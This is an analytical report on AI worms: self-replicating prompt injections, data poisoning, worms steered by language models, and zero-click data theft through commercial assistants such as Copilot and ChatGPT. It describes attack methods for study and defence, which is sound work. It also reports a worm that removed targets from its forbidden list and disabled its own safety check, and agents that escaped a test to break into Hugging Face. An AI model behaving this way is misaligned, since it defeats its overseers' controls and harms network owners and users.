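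The evidence shows that self-replicating prompts exist, as OpenAI's title says, but not that they sustain an outbreak. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) describes the injections as "spreading across agents in simulations", but in the examples the agents copied the text into their own emails and files. Antipov writes that the next agent would be infected if it read the text. That is likely enough with email, but an agent may respond differently to text quoted at the bottom of a reply than to the original message. Neither CBINEWS nor Antipov gives a success rate.

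Even so, the results fit well with the view that a prompt worm is prompt injection with a copying step. The researchers only had to give their existing kind of attacker a further goal. The email case supports this view especially well because many mail programs already quote the original message in a reply. The instruction to quote it and the request for Spanish are both harmless, so neither would conflict with a model's safety training. The attack seems to have needed no jailbreak, whereas Cohen and colleagues had made one a standard part of a self-replicating prompt.

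OpenAI's response also fits this view. As part of its general protection against prompt injection, OpenAI made self-replication one of the goals GPT-Red pursues during the training of future models. According to Antipov, OpenAI calls self-replication a new property of such injections, but a new property does not have to mean a new class of malware.

### Why the disguises work

Several of the attacks GPT-Red found took the form of system warnings, messages from tools or saved notes from an earlier session. Research on ordinary injections explains why these forms might help an attack. Developers separate the parts of a model's input with role tags, which are supposed to show where each part comes from. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found that models identify the source of a passage largely by its style rather than its tag. Text from a web page that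 reads like a model's reasoning can therefore pass for the model's own thoughts. The researchers used this finding to design new attacks and predict when injections would succeed.

On that account, a fake system warning in data works because it reads like a system warning, whether the instruction that follows is to delete a file or to copy the attack. The same confusion may help the attack copy itself again, because a model that finds an instruction in notes an earlier agent left for it has some reason to treat the notes as its own. However, Ye and colleagues studied injection in general and didn't test worms.

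Coding agents have the same weakness. Antipov reports a test of 11 popular agents in which malicious instructions in a project's ordinary files could push ten of them towards running a dangerous command in at least some scenarios. An attack that copies itself into code comments would need vulnerable agents like these to read the comments.

### How the attacks differ

Prompt injection and jailbreaking can each occur without the other, though people often confuse them, as Brodt and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who talks a chatbot into explaining how to make a weapon has jailbroken it but hasn't hijacked anyone else's application. An email that makes Dana's assistant answer in Spanish is an injection, even though no safety rule forbids answering in Spanish.

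The table compares these attacks with the two kinds of data poisoning and with prompt worms.

| | Jailbreak | Indirect prompt injection | Training poisoning | Retrieval or memory poisoning | Prompt worm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it corrupts | The model's behaviour in a conversation | An application's handling of a task | The model itself | Documents or memories that an application looks up | What one application after another stores and sends |
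| Who supplies the input | Usually the user | An outsider, through content the application reads | Anyone who can get documents into the training data | An outsider whose text the application stores | An outsider at first, then infected applications |
| Whose rules it breaks | The model developer's | The user's and the application developer's | The model developer's | The user's and the application developer's | Those of each user and developer it reaches |
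| How long it lasts | Usually one conversation | While the text is in the context | Until the developer retrains or replaces the model | Until someone deletes the entry | Until someone deletes every copy |
| Whether it spreads | No | No | Not by itself, though every copy of the model has it | Not by itself, though it can affect everyone who shares the store | Yes |
| Who suffers | Third parties, if anyone | Mostly the user | Potentially anyone who uses the model | People who rely on that store | Users and the people they write to |

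The entries describe typical cases. If a user injects a prompt directly into a company's chatbot, for example, the company is the victim.

Suppose the supplier's email to Dana is fake and contains an instruction to mention the prices her other customers pay. If she has her assistant answer it immediately and the model complies, the attacker learns the prices. This is an indirect prompt injection, and the attack ends with that reply.

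But the assistant has also stored the message. A week later it retrieves the message while drafting an answer to a customer, and the customer learns the prices too. The attacker has poisoned the database, and the instruction can take effect whenever the assistant retrieves the message, until somebody deletes it. If the assistant had saved the instruction in its long-term memory instead, it might affect emails that had nothing to do with deliveries.

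Perhaps the model refuses to reveal the prices because it was trained to be careful with confidential information. The attacker then rewrites his email and puts the request inside a role-play that overcomes the refusal. The role-play is a jailbreak, although an outsider wrote it rather than the user.

So far only Dana's correspondence is affected. To make a worm, the attacker adds an instruction to repeat the whole passage in every email the assistant writes. Dana's reply then carries the passage to the customer, whose assistant stores it, and the prices in the customer's mailbox are now at risk too.

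The worm in this example is an injection that contains a jailbreak and persists through retrieval poisoning. Not every worm needs all three. The trainer's email seems to have needed no jailbreak, and the image-based form of Morris II had the mail program forward it without waiting for a database search. But every prompt worm needs the injection, because without it no model would follow the instruction to copy. This is the best argument for describing a prompt worm as an injection with a copying step.

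### Training poisoning

Data poisoning changes the model itself through its training data. Dana's fake email doesn't change her assistant's model, and would poison it only if a developer later used her mail as training data. An attacker who poisons training data has to act long before the harm occurs. Many of these attacks later need a short trigger in the context, but the rest need nothing there.

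Poisoning a model takes fewer documents than one might think. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) was a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document began with normal text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

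In these experiments, the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their percentage of the training data. The attack was unreliable with 100 documents, but 250 were enough for every size of model. Those 250 made up about 0.00016% of the training text for the largest model, which had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. People had often assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the data, which would make large models much harder to poison.

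Producing gibberish is a simple and fairly harmless behaviour. It isn't clear that 250 documents would teach a model something more complicated, or that the result holds for much larger models. The attacker must also get the documents past any selection the developer applies.

A worm could leave several hundred copies of itself in a company's archives, and if the company trained a model on those archives, all the copies would be in the training data. If a fixed number of documents is enough to poison a model, the size of the archive would offer little protection. This is speculative, because the researchers designed their documents to implant one behaviour and a worm's text has a different purpose.

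### What copying changes

People who regard worms as a separate threat can accept nearly all of this and still argue that copying is more than a minor detail. There is a precedent in web security. In 2005 the Samy worm spread between profiles on the social network MySpace through script injection, in which text from one visitor runs as a program in another visitor's browser. The flaw was known, and the remedy was to filter such text properly. But the worm reached more than a million profiles in less than a day, and MySpace had to take the site offline. Brodt and colleagues consider script injection more similar to prompt injection than SQL injection is, because both act inside an application and can affect many people.

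How much copying adds depends on the reproduction number R. Suppose the attacker's own emails infect *N* assistants, and R is constant and below one. The outbreak then reaches on average

*N* + *N*R + *N*R² + … = *N* / (1 − R)

hosts. With R = 0.2, copying adds a quarter to what the attacker achieved by himself. With R = 0.5 it doubles the total, but he could have done the same by sending twice as many emails. With R = 0.9 the total is ten times as large. If R is above one, the sum has no limit, and an outbreak that survives its first few hops can grow until it runs short of uninfected hosts. The deflationary view is therefore about right on scale when R is low, and badly wrong when R is above one.

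Defenders who concentrate on injections can answer that their work also lowers R. Let *k* be the average number of assistants that receive the worm from each host, and *s* the chance that it infects any one of them. Then R = *ks*. If *k* is 5 and *s* is 0.3, R is 1.5 and the worm can spread. A filter that stops two-thirds of these infections reduces *s* to 0.1 and R to 0.5, so the outbreak dies out. In this respect a worm may be easier to stop than the injection it relies on, because the same filter would be much less useful against a thief who wants one company's secrets and can keep rewriting his email until something works.

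A weakness of this reasoning is that it relies on an average chance, *s*, as if each assistant were a separate obstacle. If many companies use the same model with the same filter, a text that gets past one filter will tend to get past the others. An attacker with an automated system like GPT-Red could look for such a text before sending the first email. The filter might then stop two-thirds of all injections in testing but hardly any copies of this worm.

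Copying may also produce variation. A model that rewords the instructions slightly creates a new version, and versions that later models copy more readily would become more common without any work by the attacker. An injection that is never copied can't change in this way. Cohen and colleagues counted only exact copies as successes, so their tests could not have shown whether such variation occurs.

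PromptRiskDB is a public database that uses the identifiers of ATLAS, the US non-profit MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It lists prompt self-replication as a separate technique, with Morris II as an example. But the defences it lists include guardrails on the model's input and output, guidelines for the model and alignment training, all of which a security team would also want against ordinary injections. By the test that Souppaya and Scarfone's advice suggested, the entry does little to justify a separate category.

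Copying more clearly changes who has to defend. In an ordinary injection, the malicious email comes from an outsider, so Dana's company can at least be more suspicious of mail from strangers. Once the worm has spread, the customer receives it from Dana, whom he knows and whose emails he wants his assistant to read. ILOVEYOU relied on the same kind of trust to spread.

The harm also falls on different people. If Dana's company saves money on protection, an ordinary injection mostly harms the company and the people whose data it holds. A worm may harm its customers and their correspondents more than the company, which may not even notice. A customer can protect his own assistant but can't repair Dana's, which may send the worm again after he deletes it from his mailbox. The firms that supply the assistants or run the mail services are better placed to act, because they can look for the same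 text in many mailboxes and stop it in all of them.

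## The view that code worms steered by language models are the larger danger

The firms that supply AI assistants could do little against a worm that runs a free model on hijacked computers and breaks into machines whose owners may not use AI at all. Some researchers therefore worry less about prompts that copy themselves than about software that can work out how to attack each machine it reaches.

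Their case starts from a weakness of classic worms, whose authors choose the attacks in advance. WannaCry relied on a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched months earlier, and patched machines were safe from that attack. Some worms carry several attacks, but defenders can identify them all by studying one copy, then defend against each.

Human attackers are more flexible than classic worms. If a skilled team finds its first method blocked, it looks for a forgotten server or a reused password. This work is slow and expensive, so attackers mostly save it for valuable targets. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, argue that a worm steered by a language model could tailor its attack to every machine and still spread as widely as a classic worm. It wouldn't have to discover unknown flaws, because most real attacks use bad settings, unpatched published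 flaws and similar weaknesses.

They also stress that each new infection costs the attacker nothing, because the worm runs on stolen computers. The same is true of classic worms, and prompt worms run on AI services that other people pay for, so the new element is the tailoring.

### The Toronto worm

Guan and colleagues, most of them at the University of Toronto, built such a worm and released it on an isolated network. They withheld many details to avoid helping criminals. The worm has two main parts. One is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its parameters. They do not name the model, but it dates from 2025, fits on a single graphics processor (GPU) with 80 gigabytes of memory, and had no extra training for the task. The other is a harness, the program that gives the model its tools, keeps notes for it and limits what it can do at each stage.

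The worm searches the network for machines, examines one, tries to get in, tries to gain administrator rights, and then installs and starts a copy of itself. Small models tend to lose track during such a long task, so the harness checks that each stage has succeeded before the model can start the next, and makes the model abandon an approach that keeps failing. The harness calls the model separately to plan an attack, check the plan against earlier failures, take one action and summarise the result. Copies of the worm share any passwords they find. A copy on a weak device, such as a camera, sends its model queries to a copy on a machine with a GPU.

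When the researchers left the model to work out from scratch how to copy the worm, it kept making errors. They then wrote tools for the routine steps and had the model deal only with whatever went wrong.

The test network had 33 virtual machines, including Linux servers, Windows machines and simulated internet-connected devices. The researchers planted at least one weakness in each, such as a published software flaw or a default password. They ran 15 seven-day trials, each starting from one machine, with no human help.

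On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, gained administrator rights on 23.1 machines and started copies on 20.4 of them. The copies went through about five generations on average and seven at most. The paper says that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 of 33 machines is 70%. Dividing 23.1 by 31.3 gives 73.8%, so that figure appears to be the share of identified vulnerabilities that the worm exploited. The paper correctly states that 61.8% of the network received a copy.

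Single attempts often failed. The worm identified the weakness in 82% of attempts, but its attempts at exploitation succeeded only 44% of the time. Once it controlled a machine, it copied itself 88% of the time. In two-thirds of the exploitation failures, the model had chosen a suitable attack but carried it out incorrectly, often because of a simple coding error.

The worm made up for this by trying again. If each attempt had an independent 44% chance of success, the worm would succeed on about 82% of machines within three attempts (1 − 0.56³) and about 94% within five. The actual rate after seven days was 70%, which suggests that some machines were much harder than others and that repeated attempts helped less on those.

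Three of the 33 machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts on them. It had no internet access, so the researchers supplied published instructions in a database it could search. The model didn't have to discover new flaws or find the instructions online, but the test still supports the argument about patching, because a worm that can use new instructions isn't limited to the flaws its author knew about.

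The worm also sometimes changed its own code. The researchers had given it a list of addresses it must not attack, and it sometimes removed a machine from the list before targeting it. Several times, a copy of the worm disabled a safety check that had stopped its own copies from starting. Nobody had instructed it to do either. The researchers had expected safeguards within the worm's reach to be unreliable, and the main containment, which ran outside the virtual machines, held.

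The researchers excluded one run from the results because they had accidentally left the test network's management passwords among the worm's files. The worm found the passwords, shared them among its copies and spread much faster. After 80 hours the researchers tried to shut down every copy by hand but missed one, which spread through the network again.

### What the Toronto tests left out

In his newsletter *Import AI 467*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) announced that self-sustaining AI viruses "are here". That claim goes a little further than what the experiments showed. A self-sustaining worm would have to run its model on GPUs it had captured, and the worm in the 15 main runs didn't. The researchers had too few GPUs to put real ones in every copy of the test network, so all the runs shared 30 GPUs outside the network. Each new copy of the worm sent its questions back through its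 ancestors to the first machine, which passed them to the shared GPUs. The main runs therefore couldn't test the claim that the worm has no central point that defenders could switch off.

Guan and colleagues tested separately whether the worm could use captured GPUs. They gave it full control of a GPU machine and had it install the model there and start a copy of itself that used that model. This worked in 68.8% of 32 attempts. Both halves of a self-sustaining worm therefore work fairly well, but the researchers did not show them working together over a whole outbreak.

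The shared pool also affected the worm's speed. Each run could make about ten requests at once from the start, whereas a real attacker might begin with a single GPU. But this capacity didn't grow when the worm captured more machines, which may be why infections at first rose linearly rather than exponentially. The worm took about five days to reach half the network, because each target required hundreds of calls to the model. The Morris worm, by comparison, spread within hours.

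The network was also easy to attack. It had no antivirus software, active firewall or other active defence, and every machine could reach every other. On at least one machine, the worm started with a valid login and only had to gain administrator rights. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that a real network would include hardened machines as well as vulnerable ones, and that their results don't measure whether the worm could find the weak machines or survive on a network where defenders were watching for it.

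### From copying files to breaking in

Before the Toronto worm, researchers had mostly studied whether a model could copy itself, leaving aside whether it could first break into another machine. Live Science's *AI can now replicate itself* describes the best-known study, which researchers at Fudan University in China released in December 2024. They gave two open-weight models tools for controlling a computer and told them to make working copies of themselves. Over ten trials, Meta's Llama model succeeded 50% of the time and Alibaba's Qwen model 90%. In one scenario the model had to copy itself before someone shut it down, and in another it had to make a copy that would also copy itself.

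The researchers concluded that AI had crossed a "red line". *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line*, an online commentary, argues that the experiment fell short of the threshold for autonomous replication used by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. The commentary accepts that the models copied themselves and adapted when something went wrong, but they had instructions to do so and suitable hardware. Guan and colleagues place the Fudan group's later work among studies that show a growing ability to self-replicate but don't test whether a model can spread by breaking into varied machines.

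The British government's AI Security Institute split replication into smaller tasks and tested seven leading models on them. It found that the models were good at obtaining computing power but struggled to install copies on it and to keep their access, and that no model could perform every task.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), from the AI safety group Palisade Research, also tested the break-in. An agent had to find a flaw in a web application, obtain login details and start a working copy on the captured server. Qwen3.6-27B, running on a single GPU, succeeded in 33% of attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% and GPT-5.4 in 33%, although these two installed a Qwen model rather than themselves. A successful copy could then attack another machine.

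The success rate of Anthropic's leading models rose from 6% to 81% within 12 months, according to an expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. The Toronto worm's error rate may therefore be a poor guide to how a newer model would perform in the same harness.

### Anthropic's tests on cheap devices

GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory are common in data centres but not in homes. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) considers whether a worm could spread without such GPUs by carrying a small model to devices such as TV boxes and smart ovens. Writing for Anthropic on 12 October 2026, Zhou and Freeman suggest that small models may be only months away from being capable of this.

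Their team tested parts of the process separately. The table combines their account with details from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* and La Nouvelle Tribune's French-language news article *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026).

| Test | Model | Result | What made it easier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a model on cheap devices | Gemma 4, 26 billion parameters | Ran across 15 Android TV boxes at 0.39 tokens per second | The researchers, not a worm, divided the model among the boxes |
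| Getting a model to run on unfamiliar hardware | Qwen3.5, 9 billion parameters | Worked on eight of nine types | Several types were far more powerful than a TV box |
| Spreading from machine to machine | GLM-5.2, 744 billion parameters | Reached all eight machines in four of five trials, and seven in the other | The machines were emulated Android devices that required no login, and GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server |

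In the third test, GLM-5.2 installed Llama 3.1 8B, a model with about 1% as many parameters, on each device instead of copying itself. GLM-5.2 takes up more than a terabyte and couldn't have run there. None of the other open-weight models in the test, including those small enough to run on the devices, completed the sequence without GLM-5.2's help.

Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 at this task by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. That may well happen, but it would only show that small models can pass a test in which breaking in was trivial. The researchers call the result an upper bound on real-world success, La Nouvelle Tribune reports.

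Such a worm would also be very slow. At 0.39 tokens per second, a passage of 1,000 tokens takes about 43 minutes. If a target required 300 calls to the model and each produced 500 tokens, the TV boxes would need more than four days to generate the text. According to *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, an article on the Czech news site Centrum.cz, it took 28 to 51 hours just to get the smaller model running and 71 to 150 hours for the larger one. The larger model also needs 15 boxes for each copy, so the worm would have to capture 15 more before it could reproduce once.

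However, later copies might do better than earlier ones. When the 9-billion-parameter model passed notes to the next generation, its success rate in getting a model to run rose from 45% to between 61% and 84%. The model did not change, but later copies could read about earlier mistakes. A classic worm can't improve in this way unless its author planned for it.

To estimate how far such a worm might spread, Anthropic used the example of Kimwolf, a network of more than two million hijacked devices, most of them Android TV boxes. A network of that size could hold about 133,000 copies of the larger model, with combined computing power of at most about 40 Nvidia H100 data-centre GPUs. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026) reports that the researchers considered their estimates rough because they relied on one kind of gadget and one earlier outbreak.

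Zhou and Freeman think the number of infections might double within days. Whether the worm kept spreading would depend on how fast people removed it. La Nouvelle Tribune cites the clean-up of Mirai, in which internet providers that quarantined infected customers cleared 92% of infections in 14 days. If they removed the same share of the remaining infections each day, the number halved about every four days. At that rate of removal, an AI worm that took a week to double would shrink, while one that doubled every two days would still grow.

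### The three kinds of worm compared

The table below compares typical examples, though real attacks can mix the types.

| | Classic worm | Model-driven code worm | Prompt worm |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is copied | A program | A program, and also a model if the host can run one | Instructions in text or another input |
| What it exploits | Flaws or weak passwords that its author chose | Whatever weaknesses the model can find and use on each machine | A model's difficulty in telling instructions from data |
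| What the host must run | The vulnerable software | Any system the worm can break into and run on | An AI application that reads outside content and passes content on |
| Whether copies vary | Only as its author programmed | The attacks vary from host to host, and the program may change too | They may, if a model rewords the text |
| Whether one patch stops it | Often, if the worm relies on one flaw and everyone installs the patch | No, a patch closes only one route | No patch removes the weakness, though a provider may be able to block a known text |
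| Where the computing power comes from | The infected machines | Captured machines with enough power to run the model | The AI services that its victims use |

Classic worms and code worms differ less on patching than they appear to. Many owners never install patches, and no patch fixes a reused password, one of the weaknesses the Toronto researchers mention on CleverHans, a website where they explain their work to general readers. A classic worm can also exploit reused passwords, but its author must decide in advance where it will look for them and what it will do with them, whereas a code worm's language model can decide this as the worm spreads.

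Where a worm gets its computing power matters more for defence. A prompt worm depends on the AI services it infects, so their providers can retrain the model, add a filter or suspend accounts. Guan and colleagues argue that such controls are irrelevant to a worm running an open-weight model, because nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. Safety training also offers little protection, because an attacker who controls the computer can keep rephrasing a request until one version works.

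A code worm could instead steal login details for a commercial AI service, as TechRadar's *AI model 'self-replication' is only months away, Anthropic says* explains. It could then use a stronger model without carrying one, but the provider might notice and cut it off.

Prompt worms have the advantage of being small. A few paragraphs of text can travel in a normal email, while a code worm may have to move many gigabytes and find a powerful machine to run on. A prompt worm can also use the permissions that people have already given their assistants, so it doesn't need to break in.

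### Whether real networks would be harder

In comments quoted by Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, offensive security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly compared the test environments in Palisade's study to "soft jelly". He expected much less alarming results on a company network with even medium monitoring. He also thought that sending 100 gigabytes across such a network for every new victim would attract attention. His objection to the test environments applies equally to the Toronto network and Anthropic's emulated devices.

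The objection about size applies only partly to the Toronto worm. Five of the 33 machines were meant to have GPUs, and the worm needed to install its model only on those. The other copies were ordinary software that sent questions to those machines. But this makes the worm depend on steady traffic between infected machines, which defenders might also notice.

One can express the first objection in terms of the reproduction number. Let *m* be the number of machines a copy can attack before someone removes it, *v* the share of them with a weakness it could use, and *s* its chance of success on one of those. Then

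R = *mvs*

In Toronto, *v* was 1 and no defender was removing copies. If *m* is 10 and *s* is 0.5, R is 5 when every machine is vulnerable, so the worm spreads quickly, but only 0.5 when one machine in ten is vulnerable, so it dies out. Monitoring would also lower *m*. The Toronto worm had a success rate of 44%, and each failure would have given a defender a chance to spot it.

Guan and colleagues reply that the limits of their test show how immature the prototype is, but do not affect their main finding that one worm can combine reasoning, copying and stolen computing power. They deliberately left out features that would have made the worm harder to detect. They took the planted weaknesses from catalogues of flaws and techniques that attackers use, and they argue that such weaknesses remain widespread in company networks.

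This is good evidence that such worms are possible, but it doesn't establish the value of *v* on a real network or how long a copy would last there. The accidental run suggests that *v* may not be fixed, since one set of stolen passwords can suddenly open many machines that have no other weakness.

Evidence from outside purpose-built test networks is mixed. Guan and colleagues cite an agent called ARTEMIS, which outperformed nine out of ten professional testers at finding ways into a live company network. They also cite a 2025 assessment of 17 models in which none completed a full attack against state-of-the-art defences. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models escaped an internal test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Models can therefore sometimes break into real companies. But ARTEMIS relied on large commercial models and did not copy itself. A worm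 would have to repeat that success many times, using whatever model it could carry or reach.

Varun Chandrasekaran, a computer engineering professor at the University of Illinois, told AFP that Anthropic's findings were unsurprising but that nobody had independently verified them. He considered human attackers using AI the biggest current threat. Anthropic disclosed one such case in November 2025, a spying campaign in which its own Claude Code did 80–90% of the work and people stepped in at only four to six critical decisions per campaign. Such attackers can choose targets, correct the model's mistakes and use a much larger model than a worm could carry.

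AI may also make classic worms more common. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms* considers what would happen if AI helped more people develop exploits that work on widely used software, give an attacker extensive control and spread without user action. The resulting worm wouldn't need a model after its release, so it could spread as fast as WannaCry without having to capture GPUs or move large files. A patch could still stop it, but perhaps only after it had destroyed the data on many machines.

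## Whether a worm that waits for a user is still zero-click

The AI-assisted worm that GovAI considers would spread without any action by its victims. Prompt worms are harder to classify, because many AI assistants do nothing until their users ask for something. The word "zero-click" can refer to the answer to any of three questions:

- Must the attacker trick someone into doing something, such as opening an attachment?
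- Must any person act at all, even for ordinary reasons of their own?
- Must a person approve the outgoing copy?

For the Morris worm, the answer to all three questions was no. ILOVEYOU had to trick people, but it mailed out copies of itself without anyone's approval. The 2025 form of Morris II doesn't have to trick anyone, but a person sends every copy.

### The case for calling Morris II zero-click

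In the 2024 version of their paper, Cohen and colleagues called Morris II zero-click because applications often pass incoming data to a model automatically, so the attacker doesn't have to get anyone to click on a link or a picture. They therefore grouped it with the Morris worm and Mirai, and contrasted it with ILOVEYOU.

Their argument is about whether the user is tricked, and on that point it holds for every form of the worm. Dana does nothing unwise when she asks her assistant to draft a reply to a customer. Advice about suspicious attachments would not protect her, and neither would ignoring the attacker's email, because the assistant stores it whether or not she opens it.

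They also wrote that the harm starts automatically when the email arrives. This is true of the active form but not of the passive one, in which the email is first stored in the database. In the 2024 paper, the assistant replies to incoming mail automatically, so Dana doesn't have to act, but somebody still has to email her.

The 2025 version covers only the passive form, in which Dana asks for a draft and sends it herself. Cohen and colleagues kept "zero-click" in the title, although the paper no longer covered the form that best fit the name.

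### Whether Dana would notice

One can object that a worm is hardly zero-click if a person could read the copy and delete it. Dana would have a good chance of noticing the worm from the 2025 tests. It had the model answer the email normally, write the worm's text twice under a separate heading, and add a numbered list of up to 20 private details. Few people who read to the end of that draft would send it to a customer. Deleting it would prevent both the theft and the next infection, because the private details leave Dana's mailbox only when she sends the email.

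The tests couldn't measure how often this would happen, because Cohen and colleagues treated whatever the model wrote as an email the employee had sent. The 2024 paper distinguishes applications that act with human approval from those that act without it, but its argument for the zero-click label doesn't use that distinction.

A supporter of the label could reply that people stop reading drafts carefully once an assistant has written hundreds of good ones. That seems likely, but the worm would then depend on inattention, much as ILOVEYOU depended on misplaced trust. A better reply is that the copy can look ordinary, as the quoted text did in OpenAI's example of the trainer's email. Dana might check every word of her own reply and never look at the quoted text below it. The objection is therefore strong against the worm that Cohen and colleagues tested, but weaker against prompt worms in general.

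### EchoLeak and later flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Security companies also use "zero-click" for attacks that steal data through commercial assistants but don't spread. The best-known example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Outlook, Teams and other Office applications. Aim Labs discovered the flaw, and its head, Itay Ravia, told The Hacker News (2025) that it was the first zero-click AI vulnerability that let attackers extract data.

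The attack began with an email to an employee that contained no phishing link or malware. Instructions in the email made Copilot include an image in its answer, with confidential data in the image's web address. Zenity, an AI security company, explains that the employee's application sent out the data automatically when it displayed the answer. Nobody had to approve the transfer or would have known about it.

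EchoLeak probably needed some user interaction, although Kundu, in *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent*, writes that it worked "without any user interaction". An application can display an answer only if Copilot has written one, so the employee had presumably asked Copilot something, though not necessarily about the email. EchoLeak had no copying step, so it could not spread to a second mailbox by itself.

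Aim Labs found the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft had a fix ready by April but delayed it after finding related problems in May, and the repair took nearly five months. Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June. Microsoft confirmed that it had fully mitigated the flaw and that customers didn't need to act. No attacker is known to have used it.

The same team, now part of the security company Cato Networks, broke into Copilot again the following year. In *ReLeak*, Simonovich (2026) announced three more ways to steal data with a malicious email. The user's role is clear this time, because the attack runs when Copilot processes the email as part of a normal request, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The employee doesn't have to open the email, click on anything or approve an action. The attacker could obtain anything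 the employee had permission to see, including emails, documents and financial information. Microsoft's protection against prompt injection failed to stop the attacks. Microsoft patched one of the three flaws on 17 September 2026 and the others on 11 and 15 November, and Cato knew of no affected customers.

SearchLeak, another flaw in Copilot, was not zero-click. It also let attackers steal emails and stored files through the address of an image, but the victim first had to click on a malicious link that made Copilot search for the data, as SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise* explains. A cautious employee could have avoided SearchLeak, but could have avoided ReLeak only by no longer using Copilot on a mailbox that outsiders could write to. Microsoft has fixed SearchLeak too.

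### ZombieAgent

ChatGPT can connect to outside services such as Gmail and store memories about its user. *ZombieAgent*, a report by Radware, the security company that found the flaws, describes four attacks that abused these features.

| Variant | What the user does | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-click | Asks ChatGPT for any task involving Gmail | ChatGPT reads the attacker's email in the inbox and sends private data to the attacker |
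| One-click | Gives ChatGPT a file that contains the attacker's instructions | ChatGPT sends private data to the attacker |
| Persistence | Gives ChatGPT such a file once | The instructions enter ChatGPT's memory, and ChatGPT follows them before it answers each later message |
| Propagation | Asks for a Gmail task, as in the zero-click variant | ChatGPT sends addresses from the inbox to the attacker's server, which emails the same instructions to them |

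Radware calls the email attack zero-click because it requires nothing "beyond normal conversation with ChatGPT", whereas the one-click variant depends on the user choosing to hand over a particular file. The user takes one action in both variants, so the distinction isn't really about the number of actions. Even so, the distinction is weak, because someone whose job is to summarise documents from outsiders would hand over the file in the course of normal work, without being tricked.

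The number of clicks in the persistence variant depends on when one starts counting, because once the user has made one mistake, every later conversation leaks data without a further one. Radware also showed that the attacker could alter a medical history in ChatGPT's memory, which might lead ChatGPT to give harmful advice.

AgentForger, another flaw in an OpenAI product, worked in a similar way. According to The Hacker News' *ChatGPT AgentForger Flaw Could Deploy Rogue Workspace Agents via a Phishing Link* (2026), one click on a link made ChatGPT build a new agent with access to the victim's connected accounts. The agent ran every hour, took its tasks from the attacker's emails and never asked for approval, because the attack had switched approvals off. The attack was therefore user-triggered, but it needed no further user action after the click. OpenAI had fixed the flaw by 8 June 2026.

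The propagation variant of ZombieAgent comes closest to a worm, but it does not replicate itself. According to Radware's technical report, ChatGPT supplies the addresses but copies nothing, and the attacker's server sends the new emails. The attack is therefore closer to spamming addresses stolen from each victim. Radware (2026) nevertheless wrote of "autonomous propagation" and a "worm-like" campaign in its press release, and Brodt and colleagues recorded ZombieAgent as self-replicating in their survey.

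The distinction matters more for defence than for growth. If each inbox yields several new victims, their number can multiply as fast as in a worm outbreak, but defenders can stop the whole campaign by shutting down or blocking the attacker's server. Mail filters also have a better chance of catching the emails, because they come from that server instead of a colleague's account. In exchange, the attacker receives the stolen data, unlike in Morris II, and can choose which addresses to attack next.

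Radware reported the flaws to OpenAI on 26 September 2025. Three days later it sent an improved version of the attack, for which it claims a 100% success rate without giving the number of attempts. OpenAI fixed the vulnerability on 16 December. Radware describes no test in which the email passed through a series of inboxes.

### SalesBleed

SalesBleed was a set of flaws in Agentforce, the AI agents that Salesforce offers with its customer-records software. Companies that use Salesforce can put a form on their website for potential customers' details, and the software saves each entry as a record. Researchers at Zenity Labs found that an attacker could hide instructions in an entry, and that an agent would follow them when it later processed the record. Infosecurity Magazine's *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* reports that Zenity's demonstration extracted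 company names and deal sizes, but that an attacker could have asked for anything the agent's search tool could reach.

Accounts differ on whether the user played a part. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the attack needed no interaction from the victim. Antipov (2026), in *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM*, writes that the instructions stayed inactive until an employee asked the AI to process the record. Both can be right if "interaction" means interaction with the attacker. Zenity uses "0click" in this sense, as in its description of a 2024 demonstration by its co-founder Michael Bargury, where routine use of Copilot was enough to compromise it.

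*Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性* (三村, 2026) reports that the attacker could also have Agentforce post phishing messages in Slack. Employees would probably trust a message from their company's own agent more than one from a stranger, but phishing works only if somebody falls for it. These posts are not known to have carried the original instructions to another agent, so SalesBleed could reach more people without being a worm. It combined zero-click data theft with user-triggered phishing.

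Zenity reported the flaws in June 2026. On 18 August, Salesforce finished fixing the flaw that let data bypass its control on outgoing web addresses. Zenity published its findings on 24 September.

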